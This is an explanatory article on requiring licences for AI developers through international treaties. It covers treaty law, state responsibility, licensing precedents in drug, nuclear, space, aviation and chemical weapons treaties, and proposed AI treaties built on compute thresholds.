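# Licensing AI developers under an international treaty

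## What a licence is, and how a treaty can require one

Treaty-based licensing is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI). States would agree to forbid certain AI research and development on their territory unless the person, company or organisation doing the work held a licence. A licence is advance permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. A state's treaty obligation to require licences is a licensing duty. Older treaties impose such duties for other dangerous work, such as making narcotic drugs, but no treaty known to be in force imposes one for AI.

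Binding international law on AI is recent. Villalobos and Maas date the first binding initiatives to 2024 in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. That year, the European Union adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature. (A framework convention sets general duties first and leaves the detail to later agreements.) Neither requires a licence for AI research, but some proposals would. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists licensing regimes alongside pauses in development and new international institutions, and some authors have drafted a treaty.

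### Some terms from AI, and one from law

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The developer's computers run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

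Lawmakers care about this figure because developers have made models more capable partly by increasing it. *Advanced AI governance* describes this approach as running existing methods with ever more computing power or data, and notes that it has drawn more sustained attention than any other route to advanced AI, though there is much dispute over how far it can go. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model can lose this label as more capable models appear.

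Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. If a better method cut the compute needed to a third, the model above would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a rule that applied from 10^25 FLOP would no longer cover it.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. An authority can later revoke the developer's licence, but it has no comparable control over the copies.

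The legal term "classification" has two senses. The first is assigning research to legal categories such as free, controlled or banned. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a division of the treaty's international body "classifies" restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. The second is secrecy classification, as when a defence ministry makes a report secret by law, so that only people with security clearance may hold it. Either can occur without the other. A state might ban a line of research whose methods are in textbooks, or keep secret some work that its own laboratories may freely pursue.

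### Licences and their neighbours

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit, its word for a licence, by six features. A statute must give an agency the power to grant it, and the grant must be administrative, discretionary and open to review by a court. The permit must also be an affirmative permission, and it must allow an act that statute would otherwise prohibit. The first four features belong to American administrative law, and a state with weaker courts might run a recognisable licensing system without all four. The last two are the core of a licence, because the authority that grants one lifts a general prohibition for a named holder on stated conditions.

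Other instruments can look much like a licence on paper. Tarn, an invented company, wants to train the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model described above.

| Rule | What Tarn must do before training | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter its name and the model in an official register | Tarn trains; the authority can penalise a missing or false entry |
| Notification | Tell the authority what it plans | Tarn trains without waiting for an answer |
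| Certification | Obtain a statement that its model or procedures meet a standard | Tarn trains, and shows the certificate to customers or officials |
| Audit | Keep records that an examiner can check | The examiner reports on what Tarn did |
| Liability after harm | Nothing | Tarn pays if the model injures someone and a court finds it responsible |
| Licence | Apply, supply evidence and wait | The authority refuses, or agrees on conditions that it can later enforce |
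| Outright ban | Nothing, since no application is possible | Tarn commits an offence if it trains |

Notification is the system most similar to licensing. Biber and Ruhl describe notice-of-intent systems, in which an applicant tells the agency about a planned activity and may go ahead unless the agency moves to stop it. If Tarn's letter goes unopened for three months, Tarn can train its model under a notice-of-intent system but would still have to wait for approval under a licensing system. Biber and Ruhl make the same distinction between general permits, which allow a whole category of activity until the agency withdraws approval, and specific permits, which leave the activity prohibited until the agency approves it. A licence in the strict sense is a specific permit.

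A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, describe licensing as a system in which an activity is unlawful until whoever wants to pursue it has proven otherwise. They would require providers of high-risk AI to show that a system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before selling it. Their proposal concerns finished products, though. A licence to train would have to come before there is a model to test, so Tarn could offer evidence only about its plans, its security, its staff and perhaps its earlier models. That is a weaker basis for a decision, so the conditions on the licence matter more.

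Certification differs from licensing in who decides. The draft EU AI Act that Malgieri and Pasquale examined required a conformity assessment (a check against listed requirements) before a high-risk system went on sale, whereas their own model requires authorisation by a public body. A certificate can also be a condition of a licence.

Malgieri and Pasquale argue against relying on liability and fines alone, partly because companies with large profits treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and partly because some harms are too serious for payment afterwards to make good. They also cite the Italian data protection authority, which blocked the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT in 2023 after people had come to depend on them. The block itself distressed some users. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that a check beforehand would have spared it the choice between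 two harms. They want licensing to complement lawsuits and audits rather than replace them, and audit results can feed into licensing decisions.

The law uses the word "licence" more loosely than the table suggests. In the National Archives' copy of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how American federal agencies act, "license" covers permits, certificates, registrations, charters and statutory exemptions. If a treaty told its parties to "license" large training runs without defining the word, some could set up a register and claim to have complied. Under article 31 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a term takes its ordinary meaning in context unless the parties intended a special one, so drafters who want to require prior permission should say so in the treaty's definitions.

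### From treaty to licence holder

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to treaties between states. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force, and Article 26 makes the treaty binding on its parties. Tarn and its chief scientist cannot be parties, so a treaty that requires licences usually binds states, which must then impose the requirement on developers. The European Union is an exception, because its member states have by treaty given its institutions the power to make regulations that bind companies directly.

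Suppose that negotiators agree on a treaty clause obliging each party to forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP on its territory except under licence. Adopting the text does not yet bind any state. A state binds itself by the means that the treaty provides, usually ratification, the formal act by which it tells other states that it consents to be bound. Between signature and ratification, article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires only that a state not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state may also attach a reservation when it ratifies, excluding or modifying a provision for itself, provided that the treaty does not forbid this and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. A government that wanted to exempt its military laboratories might try this, so the clause on reservations would deserve as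 much attention as the clause on licences.

Once the treaty is in force, the state needs a statute. Countries differ in how far a treaty can operate without one. In the United Kingdom a treaty does not change anyone's legal rights until Parliament legislates, while Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly. The difference matters little here, because a clause requiring states to run a licensing system gives a judge almost nothing to apply. Legislation has to create the offence, choose the agency, establish the application procedure and set the penalties. If parliament votes the bill down, the state is still bound, because article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from using its internal law as an excuse for not complying. A province's refusal to cooperate does not normally excuse a federal government either, because a treaty binds each party for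 its entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise.

The statute sets up or designates a national authority, the domestic agency that grants, supervises and withdraws licences. The authority examines Tarn's application and issues a licence that names Tarn, the training run and the site, and sets conditions such as a ceiling on training compute or a duty to report security breaches. Tarn's obligations then come from the statute and the licence. If Tarn breaks a condition, the authority can suspend the licence or impose a fine, or a prosecutor can take the company to a domestic court. The state deals with the treaty body, the international organisation that the treaty establishes to receive reports and check compliance.

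Under article 28, a treaty does not ordinarily bind a party in relation to acts that took place before it entered into force. If Tarn finished training its model a week before then, the duty would not cover the training unless the treaty provided otherwise. Article 28 would not exclude Tarn's continued possession of the model, because that situation has not ceased to exist, but a clause limited to training would not cover possession.

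### What a state answers for

A state is not responsible for what private people do merely because they do it on its territory. If Tarn trains an unlicensed model in a rented warehouse, the state is responsible for what it did or failed to do to prevent the run, but not for the run itself.

How much the state should have done depends on the kind of duty it accepted. A duty of result obliges the state to bring about an outcome, in this case that no unlicensed training happens on its territory. A single secret training run would put the state in breach, however hard its officials had tried to prevent it. A duty of conduct, which lawyers also call due diligence, obliges the state to take reasonable care to achieve that outcome. The fullest judicial account of how such a duty works with private companies is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011),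 an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). It concerns the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area"), where a mining company may work only if a state sponsors it. The sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules.

ITLOS read those words as a duty of conduct: "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The chamber explained that treaty drafters often write "ensure" where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every private violation but unsatisfactory to let it avoid responsibility for all of them. So a contractor's breach does not automatically make the sponsor liable. The law of the sea convention expressly exempts a sponsor from liability for damage if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate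 for securing compliance.

A statute that nobody enforces would not meet this standard. ITLOS, quoting an earlier judgment of the International Court of Justice, said that due diligence includes vigilance in enforcement and the monitoring of public and private operators. According to a note by the law firm Fietta, *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*, the tribunal's later opinion on climate change likewise requires a national system that includes legislation and administrative procedures. In Tarn's case, a state whose inspectors visit large data centres and prosecute the violations they find has probably done its duty, even if Tarn fools them once, but a state with the same statute has probably failed if it employs only two inspectors and ignored a tip-off.

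The required level of care also varies. ITLOS held that riskier activities call for stricter diligence, and that measures once sufficient may become insufficient as scientific knowledge grows. Applied to AI, that reasoning would count against an authority that kept its threshold at 10^25 FLOP after algorithmic progress let developers reach the same capability with a third of the compute. ITLOS added that a state fails in diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk because the science is incomplete.

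Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution of this kind is already a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they argue, it obliges states, without any new treaty, to regulate the risk of AI causing human extinction. This goes further than ITLOS did in 2011, when it saw only a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. Even if they are right, a general obligation to regulate would leave each state to choose among most of the instruments in the table above, so a treaty would have to require licensing explicitly.

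States can also breach a duty through the licences they grant. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice listed granting fossil fuel exploration licences among the ways in which a state may fail to protect the climate and so commit a wrongful act of its own. The passage appears in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary from an environmental law organisation. By the same logic, if the national authority licensed Tarn to do research that the treaty bans, the state could not avoid responsibility by blaming the company, because issuing the licence would be an act of the state.

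These opinions are advisory, and they interpret duties about oceans and the climate. The seabed rules also depend on sponsorship, which has no equivalent for AI companies. An AI treaty could set stricter terms, and it could apply different standards to different duties. It can sensibly require states to pass the statute, staff the authority and send in their reports, because those results are easy to check. No government can promise to catch every hidden training run, and if one failure put a state in breach, the state would have a reason not to report a hidden run it had just found.

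## Treaties that already make states license dangerous work

A state that sponsors a seabed miner must try to keep the miner within the rules, but it largely chooses how. Some treaties specify the method. Five of them, on narcotic drugs, nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation and chemical weapons, require each party to make people get official permission before they start. Their drafters had to decide who must apply and how small an activity must be to be exempt. An AI treaty's drafters would face the same decisions.

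### Drugs, reactors, spacecraft and pilots

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) contains the plainest licensing duty. The United Nations' background note *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* lists nine narrower drug agreements that came before it, six of them from 1912 to 1936. Article 29 requires parties to license the manufacture of drugs. This requirement covers both the manufacturing business and its premises, according to *Manufacture and Importation of Drugs*, a chapter in a book on drug control law. Under the same article, licensed manufacturers also need a periodical permit that specifies which drugs they may make and how much. Articles 30 and 31 extend licensing to domestic trade, imports and exports. Article 2 applies all of these controls to the drugs on the treaty's Schedule I, according to the text published by the legal database AustLII.

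An AI treaty could use the same layers of licensing. Tarn would need a developer licence, the data centre would need a site licence, and each training run would need a permit that limits its compute. The authority could then refuse one run without closing the company.

The Australian Government's *Narcotic Drugs No. 53* (1967) applies the treaty duty to manufacturers through a part on licensing them. When the United Nations' Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides that parties must provisionally control a new substance, Australian regulations may treat it as a drug under the Act without another vote in Parliament.

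State enterprises need no licence under the Single Convention, presumably because a state would be applying to itself. But article 21 limits the total that a country makes and imports, including what state factories make. Each party sends its estimates and statistics to a treaty body, the International Narcotics Control Board, which compares the two.

Licences and quotas do not help much if the authority sets the quotas badly. In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration had raised the national quota for licensed companies' production of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, by about 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, while opioid deaths rose.

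Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) requires national law to provide for a system of licensing nuclear installations and for "the prohibition of the operation of a nuclear installation without a licence". Drafters of an AI treaty could copy that wording almost unchanged to rule out schemes that only require registration. The convention covers land-based civil power plants, but not military or research reactors. It has no inspectors. Parties report on their own plants and question one another about the reports at review meetings held at most three years apart.

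Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers the many reactors that were already running when the convention took effect. A party must upgrade an unsafe plant or plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but the timing of the shutdown may take account of energy needs and of social and economic effects. An AI treaty would face the same problem with models trained before it took effect, and a similarly lenient clause could let unsafe models stay in use for years.

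Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of what private bodies do in space. Each state can choose the form of authorization, and most spacefaring countries issue licences. Article VI also makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including private ones. On a common reading, the state answers for a company's conduct as if it were its own, which goes well beyond the due diligence that ITLOS described for seabed mining.

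The duty has not stopped every unlicensed launch. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it was concerned that ground radar could not track them reliably. The company later paid $900,000 in a settlement.

Article 32 of the Chicago Convention (1944), the basic treaty on civil aviation, requires the pilot and operating crew of an aircraft on an international flight to hold licences issued or validated by the state where the aircraft is registered. Article 33 obliges other parties to recognise those licences if the requirements for them meet the treaty's minimum standards. This condition gives foreign regulators some leverage. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots held dubious licences, a number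 officials later cut. Within days the European Union's aviation safety agency suspended Pakistan International Airlines' permission to fly to Europe, and did not lift the suspension until November 2024.

### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules of the five. It bans chemical weapons and defines them by purpose: a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. The ban therefore covers chemicals that no list mentions. *Controlled Chemicals*, published by the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), describes the three lists, or schedules, that the treaty uses for monitoring.

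Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful use. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* reproduces the criteria for listing, which include lethal toxicity, similarity to a chemical already on the list, and "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and water-based inks. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, and one of them, triethanolamine, goes into shampoo.

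Only the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals include anything like a licence. Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, lets a party make, hold or use these chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protective work such as testing gas masks. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Production should take place in a "single small-scale facility" that the state has approved. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. These limits cap what the plant could make, and an inspector can check them by measuring the vessels instead of relying on records.

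The annex then makes room for other work:

- One further approved facility may produce up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Other approved facilities may each produce more than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
- A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for those same purposes is free of the treaty's declaration and inspection rules.

If a university group makes 40 g of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year for cancer research, nobody has to tell the OPCW. If the group plans to make 150 g, the state must approve the laboratory and send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before work begins, then declare the laboratory's activities every year and admit inspectors. An army laboratory that makes 40 g to test masks doesn't qualify for the small-quantity exemption, because its purpose is protective. The rules also leave a small gap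 at exactly 100 g. One paragraph covers research production above 100 g and the next covers production below it, so the treaty, read literally, would require a university laboratory that made exactly 100 g to move production to the state's single small-scale facility. Anyone who writes a compute threshold should check for the same gap.

Part VI requires both governments to notify the OPCW 30 days before any Schedule 1 transfer between them, which caused trouble even for very small amounts. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on the schedule, is also a calibration standard in tests for poisoned shellfish. The parties later amended the annex so that packages of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes need notification only by the time of transfer. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* dates that change to October 1999, two and a half years after the treaty took effect.

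The exemption for small laboratories applies to each facility separately. Twenty laboratories could each make 90 g without declaring it to the OPCW, but their output would still count towards the country's one-tonne ceiling, so the government needs its own way to track the total. In Britain, anyone who wants to produce, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, subject to limited exemptions. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 11 organisations received individual licences in 2025 for research, medical or pharmaceutical work, and two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals. Since 2010, only one British organisation a year has submitted a Schedule 1 declaration under the treaty. An AI treaty could divide oversight in the same way, with domestic licences for many developers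 and international scrutiny for a few.

For Schedules 2 and 3, the treaty mainly requires information. Sites declare what they do and may receive inspectors, but they don't need the OPCW's permission to operate. Part VII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the thresholds for Schedule 2, and Part VIII sets those for Schedule 3.

| Chemicals | A site must declare above | Routine inspections begin above |
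|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors (ingredients) in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures count processing and consumption as well as production, whereas the Schedule 3 figures count production only.

Lists also go out of date. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The treaty already banned its use as a weapon, but it was not listed in any schedule, so the declaration rules did not apply to it. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first revision of the treaty's schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. OPCW (2020) then had to explain to governments which declarations the new entries required. Two years is a long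 time in AI, where a threshold or a list of methods could be obsolete before the parties had finished amending it.

### The five duties side by side

| Treaty | Who needs permission | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs | Makers, traders, importers and exporters; manufacturing premises | Making or trading in a listed drug | The state; the International Narcotics Control Board compares its figures | State enterprises; in trade, people with authority to do medical or scientific work |
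| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Plant operators | Running a land-based civil nuclear power plant | The national regulator; other parties review reports | Military and research reactors |
| Outer Space Treaty | Private bodies | Any activity in space | The authorising state | Government missions, though the state still answers for them |
| Chicago Convention | Pilots and operating crew | International civil flights | The aircraft's state of registry; a UN agency audits states | Military, customs and police aircraft |
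| Chemical Weapons Convention | Facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals | Production for a permitted purpose | The state and OPCW inspectors | Laboratories below 100 g a year, from declaration and inspection only |

Four of the five treaties have looser rules for governments than for private companies. The chemical treaty does not, and Britain's only declared Schedule 1 facility, for example, is the defence ministry's laboratory at Porton Down. Whether an AI treaty holds governments to the same rules as companies may matter more than any threshold it sets. If it bound Tarn but exempted military laboratories, a government could move its riskiest project into one of those laboratories and remain in compliance.

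### How well the chemical treaty works

The chemical treaty also has the best public record of compliance. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states implement treaties, explains in *National Implementation Measures* that article VII obliges every party to legislate, and in particular to pass criminal law. Even a country without a chemical industry needs a statute. The *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* of Kiribati, a Pacific state of scattered atolls, places Schedule 1 chemicals in its part on offences.

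After 28 years, about a third of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still fall short of the minimum for implementing laws or have not shown that they meet it. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 193 parties, of which 166 have reported implementing laws. Only 130 have laws that cover the full minimum, which includes definitions, controls, penalties and a national authority. Governments report this information themselves, and only nine of the 27 parties with no reported law answered the latest request for it. Setting up an office proved easier than passing a law, and 192 parties have a national authority.

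Reporting is also patchy. The OPCW received declarations on past activities from 102 parties in 2024, and 76 of them met the deadline (OPCW 2025). Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites, including 11 of the world's 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities. They recorded no "uncertainties", the more serious kind of finding, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and 108 ended with a recommendation to put more information in the declaration. Because governments had declared these sites, the inspections provide little evidence about any sites that governments had hidden.

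When a chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing states should both report it. For 2023, both sides reported 28 of the 29 declared Schedule 1 transfers. For Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70 per cent. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical. The comparison is also not quite fair, because Schedule 1 transfers require advance notice as well. The figures still suggest that states can follow a few dozen dangerous shipments closely but lose track when there are hundreds. A licensing treaty that covered every modest AI experiment would risk the same problem.

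Declaration systems work poorly when a government lies. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its declaration still had gaps when the Assad government fell in December 2024. By then, OPCW investigators had attributed several chemical attacks to Syrian forces. The inspectors could at least establish that the declaration was incomplete and keep asking Syria about the gaps.

### A ban without inspectors

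The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and article IV obliges them to prohibit and prevent such work on their territory. It has no lists of controlled agents or quantity limits, and it does not require licences. Some parties license dangerous biology anyway. In the United States, a laboratory may not hold certain pathogens until federal officials approve its registration, which amounts to a licence. Rules elsewhere may be looser, and the treaty sets no common standard by which to object to them.

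The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1994 the parties opened talks on a verification protocol, whose history Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby trace to 2001 in *CBW Magazine* (2024). The draft provided for declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate. A working group on strengthening the convention began in 2023. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* follows the group's work on helping states endangered by a violation, up to draft recommendations in 2026.

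AI companies could raise both American objections almost word for word. Model weights and training methods are their most valuable secrets, and an inspector who learned enough to verify a declaration might also learn enough to help a competitor.

### How far the comparison holds

Each of the five licensing treaties attaches its duty to something physical, or to a person operating something physical. The chemical rules rely partly on bookkeeping. A Schedule 1 facility declares how much it made, received, used, sent away and kept, and inspectors can detect a missing 2 kg by comparing these figures with what is in the store. A similar check would not detect someone copying Tarn's model weights, because the original file would still be on the server.

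Ideas are harder to track than files because people can carry them in memory. The chemical treaty does not restrict their spread, and Article XI commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for permitted purposes. A chemist may therefore generally publish work that the treaty would not let her carry out in bulk. American nuclear secrecy law does restrict ideas, but it is national law, and none of the five treaties contains a similar rule. A licensing duty for AI research, as opposed to large training runs, would therefore go beyond all five treaties.

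The exemption for small laboratories would work especially badly for AI, because the size of an experiment is a poor guide to what its results can do. It is tolerable in chemistry because the harm that 90 g of nerve agent can do, though horrible, is limited by the quantity. If three people at Tarn used a trivial amount of compute to discover a way to train models with much less of it, a rule modelled on the 100 g exemption would exempt them. Once they published the method, every developer in the world might be able to train a model like Tarn's without reaching the compute threshold.

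Frontier models also fit badly into the schedules. A chemical belongs on Schedule 1 partly because hardly anyone has a peaceful use for it, so the treaty can confine it to 28 facilities with few objections. A general-purpose model may be as useful as anything on Schedule 3, and its critics fear it could be as dangerous as anything on Schedule 1, a combination the chemical negotiators never had to license.

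Large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, in buildings that are hard to hide, so a data centre is a reasonable candidate for the kind of licence that a reactor has. A treaty could also limit the number of chips at a site, much as the chemical annex limits the size of a tank.

Biology is probably the closest parallel to AI research itself. A pathogen can multiply from a tiny sample, so limits on quantity achieve little, and the same equipment can be used for medicine and weapons. States tried for six years to agree on verification in this field and failed. The failure had partly political causes, so it does not prove that verifying AI research is impossible. AI also has a physical constraint that biology lacks, as long as the most capable models need enormous data centres. That constraint weakens each time an improvement in method lets a smaller data centre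 do the same work.

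## What the proposed AI treaties would require of states

Since 2013, lawyers and AI researchers have published several proposals for a treaty to control advanced AI. The proposals differ widely in what they would require of states. Some would have states ban the largest training runs, while others would have states test or regulate them. The Council of Europe's convention, which governments have signed, leaves the choice of measures to each party. Few of these texts use the word "licence", but several of the proposals would be hard to carry out without licensing.

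### A treaty for dangerous science

The oldest of these designs is a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, which Grant Wilson proposed in 2013 in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, considered only bioengineering an immediate danger. He wanted governments to be able to add new technologies to the treaty without starting negotiations again. He also thought that national bans alone would fail, citing Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

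A body of experts would run the treaty. If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every party would have to regulate it, or even prohibit it until scientists knew more about the risks. Its developers could then try to rebut the concern. Wilson lists tools the experts might use, including total bans, reporting duties, liability and "permit requirements", but he does not say who would need a permit. The parties could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote.

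Wilson would mainly require scientists to study the risks of their field and follow a code that obliged them to monitor their colleagues and superiors as well as themselves. He suggests enforcing the code through organisations like American state bar associations, which practising lawyers must join and which punish ethical violations. The rules would be the same for public and private projects. Wilson does not explicitly propose licensing scientists, but a lawyer expelled from the bar can no longer practise, so a government that copied the model faithfully would end up licensing them.

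Laboratories whose work passed a certain level of danger would register with an international authority, give notice of regulated activities and open their records to inspectors. They would also have to meet safety and security standards or face substantial fines, and governments would be liable for significant damage caused by their own poor regulation. For Tarn, registration would mean little more than filling in a form. But Wilson also wants each state to limit the number of such laboratories to what its regulators can effectively oversee, and a register alone can't enforce a limit. If the limit is 30, an official has to be able to refuse the 31st applicant, which makes the system a licensing system. Wilson explicitly mentions licensing for one kind of equipment, repeating the biologist George Church's suggestion of licensing DNA synthesisers, the machines that make genetic material to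 order.

Wilson is more lenient on publications. Another expert panel would decide when the risk of releasing a finding outweighed the benefit, and the scientists would then redact the sensitive details and publish the rest. Wilson had in mind the altered H5N1 bird flu virus of 2011. An American advisory board wanted to keep its details out of print but had no power to suppress them. Redaction probably suits a genetic sequence better than an AI training method, because a paper on a training method may be sensitive throughout.

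In a companion piece, *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) looked for an organisation that could produce such a treaty. They considered the UN General Assembly and several UN agencies, whose mandates covered the technologies only in part, and concluded that a new body was perhaps the best option. They also warned that some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties.

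In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) called Wilson's plan possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. Their survey also covers a suggestion by the American judge Richard Posner that is closer to a licence than anything Wilson asks of scientists. Posner suggested that a federal board review dangerous research projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

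Sotala and Yampolskiy took the objections to regulation seriously. One uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and limits elsewhere could give it more reason to hurry. AGI might also need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and so be easier to hide. Researchers who thought the fears overblown might obey only the letter of the rules, and critics had pointed out that nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and narrower AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy were still "generally supportive of regulation", because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not claim to know which form of regulation would work best.

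They noted, however, that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which governments might be able to detect. Most later proposals depend on this and regulate large training runs, partly because such runs are hard to hide. A compute threshold also lets drafters specify which runs are covered without first defining AGI.

### Bans, and the work they leave legal

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed two such thresholds. (Later papers credit Akash Wasil as a co-author.) Above the higher one, initially 10^24 FLOP, each party would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems. Tarn could not train its model or, if it had already done so, keep it. A separate clause would ban AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute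 they use.

The state must regulate systems between that threshold and a lower one, initially 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system in this range "must show" that they are following appropriate rules and safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The draft does not specify when they must show this, or to whom. A party could require a licence before training, or let developers train first and review their paperwork a year later.

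Other duties in the draft make the relaxed approach difficult. Article IV requires each party to have a tested plan for quickly detecting and halting dangerous development, for example by stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the upper threshold. To do this, officials would need advance notice of any run that might come near the threshold and the power to hold it back, which together make up most of a licensing system.

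The draft also has the same kind of gap as the chemical treaty. It bans systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate systems below that threshold, so neither rule covers a system at exactly 10^24 FLOP.

At first the parties would enforce these requirements themselves. Miotti's draft commits them only to negotiate in good faith on creating an international agency, which would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and do its own research on powerful AI. The moratorium could end if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. In the meantime, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which the draft assumes they will have to lower as algorithms improve.

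Some designs would let a single developer work above the limit that applies to everyone else. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several, including a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues for an international joint AI lab. In effect, the treaty would license one developer and refuse all others. Both designs also set a higher limit that even the joint laboratory could not exceed.

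Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in November 2025 and a conference version in July 2026. Under the agreement, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. People could keep using today's AI applications. Verification takes up much of the design because the leading members would not trust each other.

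Miotti's prohibitions concern AI systems, whereas Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that could lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The agreement's international body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Governments would therefore need something like a licence for the permitted research, because they would have to know who is doing it in order to monitor it, and would need some way to make them stop. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

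### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international body checks whether a country regulates AI to an agreed standard. The body certifies the country, and national regulators oversee the companies. To press governments to meet the standard, participating states refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they may also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

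The certifying body, an International AI Organization, would resemble the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping. It would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their legislation, and puts those with weak controls on a black or grey list.

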